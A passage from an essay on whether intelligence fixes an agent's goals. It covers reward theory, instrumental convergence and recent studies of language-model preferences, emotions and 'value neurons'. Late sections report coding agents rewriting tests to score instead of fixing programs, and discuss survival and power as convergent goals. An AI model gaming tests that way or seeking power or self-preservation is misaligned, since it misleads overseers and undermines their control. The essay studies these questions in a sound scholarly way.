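- anything else a programmer might write, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance or invent a better solar cell

If Byrnes is right, a capable agent needs only the drives that intelligence requires, though he isn't sure which drives those are. Even curiosity may be needed only early on. But a machine rewarded for both counting grains of sand and learning new things might come to value discovery for its own sake before its designer removed the reward for learning.

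Byrnes thinks that intelligence doesn't require social drives, mainly because some sociopaths understand the world very well and carry out elaborate plans. He bases this on a couple of people he has known, and he thinks these people do have social drives, though unusual ones. So his examples suggest only that an agent can be intelligent without the usual human social drives.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends the orthogonality thesis on the grounds that a system's reward function can be replaced. He argues that designers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward function. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to collect points by moving in circles endlessly instead of playing the game as its makers intended. Dung concludes that an opponent of the thesis would have to show that certain abilities require certain final goals.

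He leaves open whether every reward could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence rather than skill at one game. A machine rewarded only for counting sand on one beach would have little occasion to learn chemistry or diplomacy. He also assumes that the reward function determines the final goal, using "goal" in a broad sense that covers any suitable pattern of behaviour. In a stricter sense of the word, a learner's goal may turn out to be something that merely accompanied the reward. Replacing the reward function can therefore change an agent's goals, but may not give it the goal its designer intended.

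### Understanding morality without caring about it

The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that intelligence and moral sensitivity develop together. As Dung describes his argument, Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths to support the claim that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence depend on each other. If so, a highly intelligent system would tend to acquire moral sensitivity as it learned. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence should be able to reconsider whether making paperclips is a worthwhile goal, since people can reconsider their own goals.

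Dung replies that an agent can reason very well about what it ought to do without caring about the answer. A paperclip maximiser may be able to reconsider its goal, but it has no motive to change it, because changing it would normally lead to fewer paperclips.

Yet people do revise their final goals. Dung suggests that human final goals may really be basic drives, such as the need to breathe, which nobody can reason away. This answer works only if being a good parent doesn't count as a final goal, although many parents pursue it for its own sake. More convincingly, he suggests that human goals and reasoning may be closely connected, while in many artificial systems the process that sets the goals is separate from the reasoning. If so, the dispute is partly about how people will build these systems.

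The mathematician Olle Häggström describes another way intelligence could lead to morality. Suppose there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence could know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Then a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% towards the link between judgment and motivation. But Dung notes that people who believe in objective moral truths are probably less likely to accept that link.

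He also thinks the argument misunderstands the link. Philosophers who defend the link are defining what counts as a sincere moral judgment. They accept that an ethics professor might give excellent moral advice and feel no pull to follow it, but they say she isn't making real moral judgments. They could say the same about a machine that said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Häggström might answer that a machine unable to make real moral judgments isn't superior to humans in every way. That may be true, but the machine could still be very good at making paperclips.

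### A task that no reward can express

An agent also can't pursue a goal it has no way to represent. Reinforcement learning usually uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward function can express certain tasks.

Suppose Ruth buys a robot that serves her daughter milk or juice at breakfast and again at supper. Ruth wants the girl to have each drink once a day, in either order. The robot's state records only which meal it is. Let the reward be $a$ for milk at breakfast, $b$ for juice at breakfast, $c$ for milk at supper and $d$ for juice at supper.

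| Breakfast | Supper | Acceptable to Ruth? | Reward per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | Juice | Yes | $a + d$ |
| Juice | Milk | Yes | $b + c$ |
| Milk | Milk | No | $a + c$ |
| Juice | Juice | No | $b + d$ |

Breakfast and supper come equally often whatever the robot does. The rewards for the two acceptable routines add up to $a + b + c + d$, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable ones. Suppose both acceptable routines are optimal, so each earns the highest possible amount, $M$. Together they earn $2M$, so the unacceptable routines also earn $2M$ together. Neither can earn more than $M$, so each earns exactly $M$ and is optimal too.

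Discounting makes no difference, because it shrinks both supper rewards by the same factor. Ruth could let one acceptable routine earn more than the other, but she couldn't make both earn more than both unacceptable ones, because that would require the two sums to differ, and they are equal.

She could settle for one acceptable routine by setting $a$ and $d$ to 1 and the others to 0. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can always make any single routine of this kind optimal. But the robot would then have a different goal from Ruth's. If the milk ran out one morning, it would serve juice at both breakfast and supper, because juice at supper earns 1 and milk at supper earns 0.

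### Adding memory

The limit disappears if the state also records what the girl drank at breakfast. The robot can then get a reward of 1 for serving the other drink at supper, and 0 for everything else. Both acceptable routines earn 1 a day, and both unacceptable ones earn 0. If there is no milk at breakfast, the robot serves milk at supper, provided someone has bought more by then.

Miura, in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), discusses the same two-state case and studies using several rewards at once. For instance, Ruth could score milk and juice separately and require at least one point a day on each.

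Such tasks are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues tested 200 randomly generated tasks at each setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no fitting Markov reward. Tasks tended to be hardest to express when their acceptable routines differed widely.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the exact conditions under which a reward can express a goal. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories, meaning sequences of what happens and what the agent does, and among gambles on histories. The preferences must first meet four standard conditions:

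- The agent can compare any two gambles, even if only to say that it is indifferent.
- Its preferences never go round in a circle.
- If it prefers one gamble to another, it still does when both are mixed in the same way with a third.
- For anything ranked between a better and a worse option, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

Under these conditions, the designer can give every history a utility and reward each step by the amount it raises that utility. However, the reward may then depend on everything that has ever happened to the agent, which takes a lot of memory. For a Markov reward, the preferences must meet a fifth condition as well. The utility of a first step $t$ followed by a history $h$ then has the form

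$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The discount γ is between 0 and 1 and can depend on the step. The first step adds its own reward and can make what follows matter less, but it can't reverse the ranking of two continuations. Ruth's ranking of drinks does reverse, since she prefers juice after milk and milk after juice.

### Fairness, caution and keeping options open

Some ordinary goals fail one of the first four conditions. Suppose Ruth wants to earn as much as she can while averaging at least two evenings a week with her daughter. A dull job would leave two evenings free and an exciting, better-paid job only one, so she prefers the dull job. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether she gets the job she picks or an unpaid year off with three free evenings a week. If she picks the exciting job, she can expect an average of two evenings, which is enough, and more money than if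 she picks the dull one, so she now prefers the exciting job. Her preference has reversed even though both jobs are combined with the same chance of the same year off.

Bowling and colleagues show that goals with this kind of constraint can violate the conditions. It seems more natural to say that the reward hypothesis covers only some of what people mean by goals than to call Ruth's goal irrational.

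Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent must combine several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce its preferences among all its possible policies only if the combination amounts to a weighted sum. Suppose a robot reads to one of two children each night, and its goal is to give as many nights as possible to whichever child gets fewer. The best policy is to split the nights equally. Under a weighted sum, however, every split is equally good if the children have equal weight, and otherwise the best policy is to read to the child with more weight every night.

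Caution causes a similar problem. A cautious agent might prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. An agent that maximises its expected total will take the gamble, because it is worth 5.5 on average. Adding memory can help here too: if the state records the total so far, the reward for each extra point can shrink as the total grows.

Ruth's energy level is a rough record of what she has eaten, so toast is worth more to her before breakfast than after it. In the homeostatic formula, her body stores much of the memory that the reward depends on.

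Skalse and Abate also prove that Markov rewards typically can't express goals about what an agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to where it started. Ruth has a goal of this type if she wants her daughter to be able to come home at any time, whether or not her daughter ever does.

These results count against the claim that a Markov reward can express every goal, but agents in general can still have the goals it can't express. Skalse and Abate outline other algorithms that could pursue some of those goals directly. The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Markov rewards being able to express every goal.

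### Installing a goal through reward

A learner may not acquire a goal from a reward function, even if the function expresses the goal perfectly. Dung mentions one requirement, which is that rewards mustn't be too rare. If a machine is rewarded only for setting twenty on-off switches correctly and starts by guessing, each attempt has about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, so the machine may never receive the reward it needs to learn the goal.

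The designer also has to be able to compute the reward. A reward for counting grains of sand is easy to compute. Byrnes lists doing whatever a human supervisor wants as another drive that a programmer might like to write, but he adds that nobody knows how.

Even a frequent and accurate reward does not determine what the learner will come to pursue. Suppose Ruth's coffee robot gets a reward whenever a sensor detects hot liquid in her cup. During training, the liquid is always coffee, and Ruth always smiles. The robot could come to pursue hot liquid, coffee, Ruth's smile or the sensor's signal, since each would have earned it the same rewards. Which it pursues depends on how it learns and which of these things it can already represent. If it first connects the reward with the sensor's signal, blocking may prevent it from learning much about the smile.

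The designer can distinguish some of these possibilities, for example by filling the cup with hot water and withholding the reward, but she can't test every situation. Ruth would prefer a robot that would carry her daughter out of a fire to one that would leave her there, but if there is never a fire, both robots receive the same reward. Abel and colleagues give a small example in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so no Markov reward can make one better than the other. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences from their account of goals because both policies lead to the same history. Excluding them is reasonable in a theory of rewards, but Ruth would still prefer the first robot even if there were never a fire.

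These problems apply to humans too, and to any other agent that gets its goals only from reward. They don't apply in the same way to a planner whose programmer writes the goal directly into the program, although the programmer must then be able to express that goal in code.

### Goals that don't last

Bostrom argues that agents usually have a reason to keep their final goals. An agent that wants to have paperclips next year is more likely to get them if it still wants them then. So an agent that can modify itself will tend to protect most of its goals from change, however odd they are.

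Some goals are exceptions because pursuing them removes them. A machine whose only goal was to have some other goal would lose that goal as soon as it succeeded. Bostrom also describes less artificial cases. An agent might drop part of a complicated goal because storing it takes more resources than it is worth. If possible partners could inspect its goals, it might also make keeping its promises a final goal, because otherwise it might miss out on good deals. It could then acquire a rather human-like goal without any social drive.

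Learning can also undermine a goal by removing the concept that the goal depends on. If Ruth's great-grandmother put out milk every night for the spirits behind the stove, and then became sure that there were no spirits, she could give up the practice, keep it as a family tradition, or decide that she had really wanted a peaceful house. Her original goal doesn't determine which of these she would do. A machine that wanted to reduce the world's supply of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, would face the same problem when it learned that phlogiston doesn't exist.

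This seems to be an exception to the claim that goals and intelligence can be combined freely. However good a planner is, it can't plan to please spirits it knows don't exist. Bostrom could reply that it might still have the goal but find nothing to do about it, and his phrase "more or less any" allows for a few exceptions. The goal of counting sand is less likely to lose its object, because any future theory of physics will probably still include grains of sand. Even so, a sand-counter that learned more geology might have to decide where sand stops and gravel begins. An agent's goals can therefore change as it learns, even if its rewards stay the same.

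### What it costs to change a goal

Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, some combinations of goals and intelligence may require much more computation or learning than others. Suppose a robot chooses among ten actions at each step and plans six steps ahead. It must compare a million sequences. If it has learned how valuable each situation is for making coffee, it can look just one step ahead and compare ten actions. This saves a great deal of computation, but the stored values are specific to making coffee. If Ruth switches to tea, a robot that plans six steps ahead needs only a new description of its goal, while one that relies on stored values has much to relearn.

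A practical agent would probably combine planning with stored values. Some of its skill would then be tied to its present goal, and redirecting the agent to another goal would take time and money. On this view, intelligence and goals are partly linked, although neither determines the other.

A defender of the thesis can reply that Ruth could have bought a robot trained to make tea from the start. High costs don't make a goal impossible, since a rich enough designer could pay them. But costs do affect which agents we should expect to see. If retraining a coffee robot is cheaper than starting again, many tea robots may still have some interest in coffee.

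The difficulty of giving an agent a particular goal also differs between humans and machines. Counting sand is an odd final goal for a human, but Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a goal like that than one with human-like values. Programmers can write the goal of counting grains in a few lines of code, while nobody can write down everything that Ruth wants for her daughter. But a learner with a simple goal may not have enough to do to become very intelligent. The goals that are easiest to write may therefore be unlikely in highly capable agents, unless designers find another way to train the agents' abilities.

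### Goals that suit almost any agent

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, because those means help achieve nearly any goal. Staying in existence is one example, and other candidates are keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources, information and greater intelligence.

Tarsney (2025) states this idea mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He imagines an agent whose final goals we know nothing about, so we treat its utilities for the possible outcomes as random. Each outcome is equally likely to be the one it prefers, and any set of utilities is possible except one that makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. The agent always maximises its expected utility and chooses at random when two options are equally good.

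Suppose such an agent chooses between a café that serves only tea and one that serves tea and coffee. Ignoring exact ties, it prefers coffee half the time and goes to the café that serves both. The other half of the time it prefers tea, which both cafés serve, so it is equally likely to choose either. Even without knowing its tastes, we can therefore expect it to go to the café with more choice 75% of the time.

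Tarsney proves the general version. If one position offers every option that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney counts both as having more power. Survival usually meets the first condition, since a surviving agent can typically do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it.

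But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. If the second café serves coffee and cocoa but no tea, it no longer offers everything that the first one does. One set of options may then be larger only in the sense that it would contain the other if we swapped some outcomes. Tarsney shows that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set in such cases, but sometimes no more likely. He also proves that no convergent instrumental goal ranks every pair of options. He thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that could gain nearly absolute power.

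Other philosophers are more sceptical. Thorstad argues that earlier theorems about power-seeking don't establish what their supporters claim. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think power is one of them. Gallow also points out that power is trivially useful if "power" just means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up. Tarsney defines power only by the agent's range of options, not by what the agent wants, but he accepts that his simplest results apply to few real choices.

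Even if the thesis is right, it mainly limits instrumental goals. A robot that only wanted to count sand would have a reason to keep its battery charged, but it wouldn't need to want a full battery for its own sake. But when Ruth is hungry, she may want toast without thinking about what she could do with the energy. So a machine can behave as if it were hungry without having anything like AgRP neurons. For this reason, Bostrom warns against calling convergent goals "drives", noting that most people have good reasons to fill in a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

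Some human goals may come from both sources. People might fear death partly because of inborn reactions to pain and danger, and partly because death would prevent them from doing other things they want to do. A machine could have the second reason without the first. Survival is also useless for some final goals. An agent whose final goal was to be switched off by noon would have no reason to protect itself after noon.

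### Limits that come from human construction

Many of the limits on human goals seem to come from how humans develop. Genes can't easily attach a reward to a concept a child hasn't learned yet, such as honesty. A designer, however, could in principle let a network learn the concept first, then find the network's representation of it and attach a reward to that. Designers can also leave out set points.

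However, building an agent out of something other than neurons doesn't automatically remove these limits. Bostrom notes that a digital mind made by copying a human brain in detail might inherit the motivations of the person it was copied from. An accurate digital copy of Ruth would want coffee in the morning and worry about her daughter. She would probably find it as hard as Ruth does to care about counting sand unless her designers changed her reward function, which would be easier to change than Ruth's.

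## What takes the place of drives in current AI systems

Nobody has made a digital copy of Ruth, but developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on huge amounts of text by people like her. Plenty of that text is about tired parents who want coffee. A language model has never been tired or thirsty, yet it can describe some tasks as fun and others as chores.

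### How a language model comes to act as if it had goals

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a network with adjustable connections learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text that often runs to trillions of words. Suppose the text reads "Ruth had been up since four with the baby, so she filled the kettle and reached for the". A model that has learned what tired people want, and how they get it, will predict "coffee" better.

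At this point, any goals in the text are those of the person it is about, and the model will continue a miser's diary as readily as a saint's. It also can't reliably follow instructions. In the second stage, developers train it to produce the words of one character, a helpful assistant. They give it examples of good conversations, then adjust it to favour the kinds of response that people rank highly for being helpful, honest and harmless. Some developers also write a long description of the character they want. The most advanced models then get further training on tasks such as maths problems, where a program can often check the answer.

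The simplest way to learn from a rating or a check is to make a rewarded reply more likely. If the model gives reply $a$ to prompt $s$ and gets reward $r$, its weights θ change by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of that reply, the gradient ∇ is the direction of change that raises it fastest, and α is the learning rate. Suppose Ruth asks about her daughter's fever, and the model is equally likely to suggest calling a doctor or to tell her not to worry. It suggests calling a doctor and gets a reward of 1. If the model's only weights are one score for each reply and α is 1, the first score rises by 0.5 and the second falls by 0.5, which raises the probability of suggesting a doctor from 50% to 73%. The reward determines how much the weights change, but the model doesn't need to receive the reward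 as input.

### Where the comparison with human drives fails

| In a person | Nearest equivalent in a language model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors for hunger, thirst and temperature | None | The model has no bodily needs to sense |
| Innate drives | Ratings and automatic checks | Developers choose them, and they normally operate only in training |
| Learning from prediction errors | Changing the weights after poor predictions and after rewards | It usually stops before the public uses the model |

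Pretraining most resembles animal learning without reward, as when a rat learns which neutral cue follows which. A language model therefore acquires concepts before rewards, while a child has rewards first. Ruth's daughter had rewards from birth but no concept of honesty until years later, whereas a language model learns a good deal about honesty from text before anyone rates its answers. Raters can then strengthen honest answers directly, without relying on an intermediate reward such as a friend's smile, although they can only reward what looks honest to them.

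The rewards also stop after training. When Ruth no longer buys juice, the sound of the fridge gradually loses its value for her daughter. A released model normally keeps the same weights, so rude users don't make it less helpful to later ones, though it can react to rudeness within a conversation. It also has no set point for helping people, so the last answer of the day is worth no less to it than the first, if either is worth anything to it.

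### Whether an agent trained by reward wants reward

Turner argues that training a system with reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward. In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was doing just before, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The network probably wasn't doing anything that involved the button.

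Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but its training has given it a tendency to collect rubbish, and pressing the button doesn't collect any. If it plans ahead, it can also see that the reward from pressing the button would train it to keep pressing the button instead of collecting rubbish. This gives it a reason to avoid the button, much as Ruth has a reason to avoid heroin.

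In response to the objection that training selects for whatever gets the most reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied the reward, such as the rubbish being in the bin. Similarly, evolution selected for having descendants, but most people don't treat that as their main purpose in life.

He applies the argument mainly to methods like the one in the formula, and accepts that a planner built to search for reward would pursue it. He also thinks many people care a little about reward. He expects that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry.

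The argument is weakest for language models, because they learn about rewards, exams and cheating from text before they are trained with rewards. If a model reasons that only the final number will be checked, then fakes the working and gets a high score, training strengthens that reasoning too. Turner conceded in 2025 that he had overlooked this possibility, and that training on human ratings may well strengthen thoughts about reward.

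Some models do seem to pursue the score. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) cites research on reward hacking, in which a system does well on its objective but departs from what its users intended. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers repeatedly caught coding agents changing the tests instead of fixing the program, or looking for the code that would score them. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. An agent that rewrites the tests is choosing reward over finishing the task, at least on that occasion.

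Once training is over, there is usually no reward to get. An agent that passes a test but leaves the program broken may be pursuing the passed test, which is one of the things that came with reward during training. This behavior is good evidence that training by reward can fail to make an agent care about the task, but weaker evidence that the agent wants reward itself. To find out whether it does, an experimenter would have to separate reward from passing the test, for instance by telling the agent that failing the test will earn the reward this time.

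### Units that track the chance of success

The brain's learning system relies on value estimates and prediction errors, so researchers can look for both inside a language model. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe, a small second network, to predict from the activity in one layer of a model whether the model would solve a problem. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with the least important, and found that it predicted about as well with fewer than 1% of them. They call the units that supply the remaining inputs "value neurons".

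To estimate prediction errors, the researchers had the model complete its solution many times from the end of each paragraph and used the results to estimate its chance of getting the answer right from there. If a paragraph raises that chance from 30% to 80%, the prediction error is 0.5, ignoring discounting. Again, a small share of the units was enough to predict these errors. The activity of one of these "dopamine neurons" peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

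To test whether the value units matter, the researchers set 1% of the units in one layer to zero and gave the model a set of maths problems. They repeated this for four layers.

| Units set to zero | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Chosen at random | 74.6% |
| Chosen by a similar probe that predicted the next word | 76.4% |
| Chosen by Wanda, an existing method for finding important units | 65.8% |
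| Value units | 20.3% |

Xu and colleagues also tested the model on factual questions after removing the units in one layer. Accuracy fell by 3 percentage points on one set and rose by 3.6 on another, compared with a fall of about 40 on two sets of maths problems. So the units seem to matter more for reasoning than for recall. The researchers call this causal evidence in their summary but preliminary in their fuller discussion. They may have simply picked units with unusually large activity, and removing those could disrupt reasoning whatever they represent.

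Before the model started to answer, the value units predicted success only slightly better than the length of the question did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the units scored 0.67 on average from the question alone, and question length scored 0.62. By the end of an answer, the units mostly scored above 0.8.

"Value" here means the chance of a correct answer, which is close to what people call confidence. A weather forecaster can track the chance of rain without wanting rain. The name "dopamine neurons" is more misleading, because dopamine changes what an animal learns, while these units don't change the model's weights as it works on a problem. When the researchers had three models write four versions of each next step and used the signal to pick one, average accuracy rose to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking at random. But the researchers set up that selection process,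 and the experiment doesn't show that a model uses the signal this way on its own.

### Emotion concepts and the assistant's character

According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic identified 171 representations of emotion concepts, such as curiosity and desperation, in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The representations track the emotional tone of a conversation, and altering them changes the model's behavior. The Anthropic researchers conclude that the model has "functional emotions" and leave open whether it feels anything.

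According to the same critique, an animal's emotions also reorganise its attention and motivation and change how quickly it decides. When Ruth sees a spider, for example, she stops thinking about invoices. The critique finds no such effects in Claude, only changes in its output.

A model can also represent fear without being afraid itself. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) observes that the fear might belong to a user, someone in a story or the character the model is playing. Changing the representation and seeing the output change doesn't show that the model itself is afraid, because any concept that helps predict text will affect the output. Better evidence would be a state that tracks the system's own history and can't be explained by the human emotions in its training text. An example would be a state that builds up as the model repeatedly fails at the same task, even when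 nothing in the conversation sounds frustrated.

### Preferences over outcomes

Whatever is going on inside, models make choices, and researchers can check whether the choices fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Because the answers varied, the researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and modelled the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ as

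$$\Phi(d), \quad \text{where } d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between the two utilities into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and the alternative has an average of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

Such utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model choosing at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circular. For the largest models, the figure was under 1%. Larger models also tended to value a situation by how likely it was to lead to a good result, as a value estimate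 does. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

Developers are unlikely to have wanted some of these preferences. By the researchers' calculations, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's. Larger models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlap in the models' training text.

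The method hides some inconsistency. The researchers asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all options. Pooling the answers can't explain why models with confident preferences so rarely have circular ones, but it means the utilities describe an average over several ways of asking.

### Sharing money with a stranger

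The dictator game tests a preference that in people might come from social drives. One player divides a pot of money, and the other cannot punish a mean offer. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had language models divide the pot. If the second player refused an offer, the first kept the whole pot, so a selfish player would offer nothing. Most of the models offered close to half.

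To compare them with people, the researchers estimated how much each model dislikes unequal outcomes. If the first player offers a share $p$, the offer is worth

$$v(p) = (1 - p) - \alpha \max(1 - 2p,\, 0) - \beta \max(2p - 1,\, 0)$$

In this formula, α is the dislike of getting more than the other player, and β is the dislike of getting less. Keeping everything is worth 1 − α and an even split is worth 0.5, so a player prefers the even split if α is above 0.5. The researchers put the typical human α at about 0.42, which makes keeping everything worth 0.58, slightly more than an even split. For Microsoft's Phi 4, α was about 1.5, so keeping everything was worth about −0.5. Exceptions included Google's Gemma 3, which always offered nothing, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which usually offered very little.

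These models have no friends whose smiles could have taught them to share, but they were trained on text about sharing, including research on games like this one. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%. Acceptance matters in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Here a refusal would have left Phi 4 with the whole pot, so its justification seems to come from a different game.

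The preference also depends on how the researchers describe the game. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% of the pot when it advised the first player, and about 44% when it played that role itself in the same story. When the researchers presented the problem as a currency trade, offers from both Llama 4 models fell to zero. That drop may be reasonable, since hardly anyone thinks a trader owes half a position to an institutional buyer. Mistral's change is harder to defend, because the same two players split the same pot in both cases.

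Changing the character had little effect on most of the models. The researchers asked models to answer as one of 60 invented people, such as an accountant or a secretary. The choice of character explained roughly two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6% in any of the other six models. Those six mostly kept offering a fair share and justified it in the new character's terms. The accountant, for example, said she valued balance.

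In a longer task, a model had to decide whether to accept a job or wait for a better offer. Cook and colleagues found that its preferences were more fragile in this task and its choices were harder to explain as those of a consistent agent.

### Whether the preferences make a model try harder

Ruth ranks her daughter's recovery above a good parking space, and she will also do more to bring it about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models also do more for the outcomes they rank higher. They first worked out how seven models ranked outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The rankings were coherent and predicted about 94% of the choices set aside for testing.

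Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Sometimes that outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking, and sometimes it was near the bottom. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which were tied to high-ranked outcomes and which to low-ranked ones.

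| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it was "world-class" against told it was "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% |

A result of 50% would mean no difference, so the outcomes that the models ranked highly had no detectable effect. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse, and that the judges could tell. The models did better work when someone urged them to, which is odd if their other preferences were outweighed by a preference for working equally hard for everybody, as developers want. The last row suggests that outcomes can matter when training has taught a model to avoid them.

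Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of more than 1,300 tasks. The models gave similar ratings when asked again. They rated coding tasks highly and repetitive ones low, and one model said it didn't want to count from one to a billion because the task was tedious. When offered two tasks, a model tended to pick the one it had rated higher in a separate session, but the researchers stopped it before it could start.

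The models also did better work on tasks they had rated highly. The ratings' correlations with overall performance were between 0.33 and 0.41, so the ratings account for roughly 11 to 17% of the variation in performance. Some of this may have nothing to do with motivation, because some of the tasks were ones a language model can't do well or at all, and a model that gives those a low rating may just be predicting that it will fail.

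Changing the prompt is a better test because the task stays the same. Telling a model that a task was pointless reliably lowered its effort and performance. Promising it $1,000 raised the motivation it reported, but rewards and encouragement had mixed effects on its work. This fits Zhou and Ackerman's results fairly well, since in both studies the wording of a prompt could change a model's performance, but promising a benefit did not reliably improve it.

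Nahum and colleagues also asked 162 people how motivated a typical human, or a typical AI system, would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated with the guesses about humans (0.47) and about AI systems (0.39), although the two sets of guesses didn't correlate with each other. For example, people thought humans would be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter and AI systems wouldn't be, but the models rated their own motivation to do it as high. The researchers suggest that models learn from text what motivates humans, and learn from later training what people expect of an AI.

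In any case, stated preferences may be a poor guide to what a model will do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* compared them with preferences estimated from choices between risky actions, and found that the estimated preferences were much better at describing what models went on to do. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested models' guesses about how much a person would pay for things. If Ruth would pay £5 for lemon cake and £3 for carrot cake, she should pay £2 to swap the carrot for the lemon. The models' guesses were not consistent enough in this way for one set of utilities to describe them. Because these guesses were about somebody else's preferences, they are only indirect evidence about a model's own.

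### Whether language models have desires

Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to argue, as many do, that language models lack desires because they only predict the next word. They say this confuses the objective that shaped a system with everything the system does. The same reasoning would imply that people only spread their genes. The argument also ignores later training, which rewards things other than prediction.

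Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether models have the representations of the world and stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires seem to require. They argue that models meet key conditions for representation on several philosophical theories. Millière and Buckner give the example of a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. It developed something like an internal map of the board, and when researchers flipped a square on the map, its next move fitted the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein find some signs of stable dispositions to act, particularly in strategy games, but less evidence than for representations. They conclude that the data don't settle whether models have minds.

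The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further. They point out that people ordinarily describe a chatbot as answering questions, and mean it literally. Answering is something one does on purpose, so if the description is correct, the chatbot must have the beliefs and intentions that make sense of it. A sceptic will deny that the description is correct. *Functional Emotion Without Character* cites Boisseau's view that a language model doesn't even imitate people, because an imitator needs some behaviour of its own to depart from. On this view, people use the model to produce imitations, as they might use a printing press.

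Sceptics also point to how much a model's answers change with the wording of the question. People also choose differently depending on whether an option is described in terms of lives saved or deaths. So this instability doesn't rule out desires, but an apparent preference explains less of a model's behaviour the more it changes with the wording.

Whether current models have desires depends on the theory of desire. On the action theory, a desire is a disposition to act. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's study seem to lack one for the outcomes they ranked highly, because they made no extra effort to bring them about when given the chance. A coding agent that tries one fix after another until the program runs shows much stronger evidence of such a disposition, so a model more plausibly wants to finish its current task than to save lives in Japan. If desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure,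 the answer depends on whether models feel anything, which none of these experiments measures. Pober's theory requires a system that predicts reward and learns from its errors. Xu and colleagues' units may do some of the predicting, but nobody has shown that a model learns from them.

The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that a system without hunger, dopamine or a childhood can come to favour even splits and rate dull tasks low, though it is unclear how deep or stable such preferences are. The mechanisms of human motivation may still have contributed to them. A model can describe counting to a billion as tedious without being able to get bored, but it probably learned to do so from people's descriptions of boredom.

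## Whether human-compatible goals require human-like machinery

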